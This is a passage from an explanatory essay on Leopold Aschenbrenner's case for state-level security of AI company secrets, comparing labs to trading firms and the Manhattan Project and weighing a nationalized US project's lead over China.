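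Aschenbrenner nevertheless believed that companies could protect these secrets. Only a few dozen people at a company need to know exactly how to carry out a particular breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely. He compared AI companies with trading firms, many of which keep their secrets and remain profitable even though an employee could ruin the firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour.

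AI companies are only partly comparable to trading firms. A trading firm can profit from a method without showing it to anyone, while an AI company that sells access to its model lets rivals study it and train their own models on its outputs. An AI company that kept its best models internal would be much more like a trading firm.

Aschenbrenner thought private security would not be enough against a determined government, because only a state can threaten leakers with prison, vet people thoroughly enough, and guard data centers like military bases. A company would be reluctant to slow its research by 10% for better security while its competitors went ahead at full speed, but he argued that the country would gain if every company slowed down. The Manhattan Project had most of these powers, but two of its physicists still gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

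Aschenbrenner also predicted that a few American companies would pull far ahead of everyone else unless their secrets leaked. Two years later, Chinese developers were still only months behind. The figures cannot show whether the secrets leaked or rivals did not need them.

A government could go beyond protecting the companies and combine them into one project. That would remove the domestic competition that now pushes them to release models, and leave China as the main rival. If the project began with a seven-month lead, the average that Epoch AI finds, China would have to fall another 29 months behind for the lead to reach three years. American limits on chip sales might help widen the gap, but China would have a strong reason to spend heavily once it knew what the project was for.

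Aschenbrenner compared a well-protected lead over China of one to two years with an unprotected one of one to two months. The public could end up further behind than China, because a secret state project would have no customers and ordinary researchers could not pay for a competing one.
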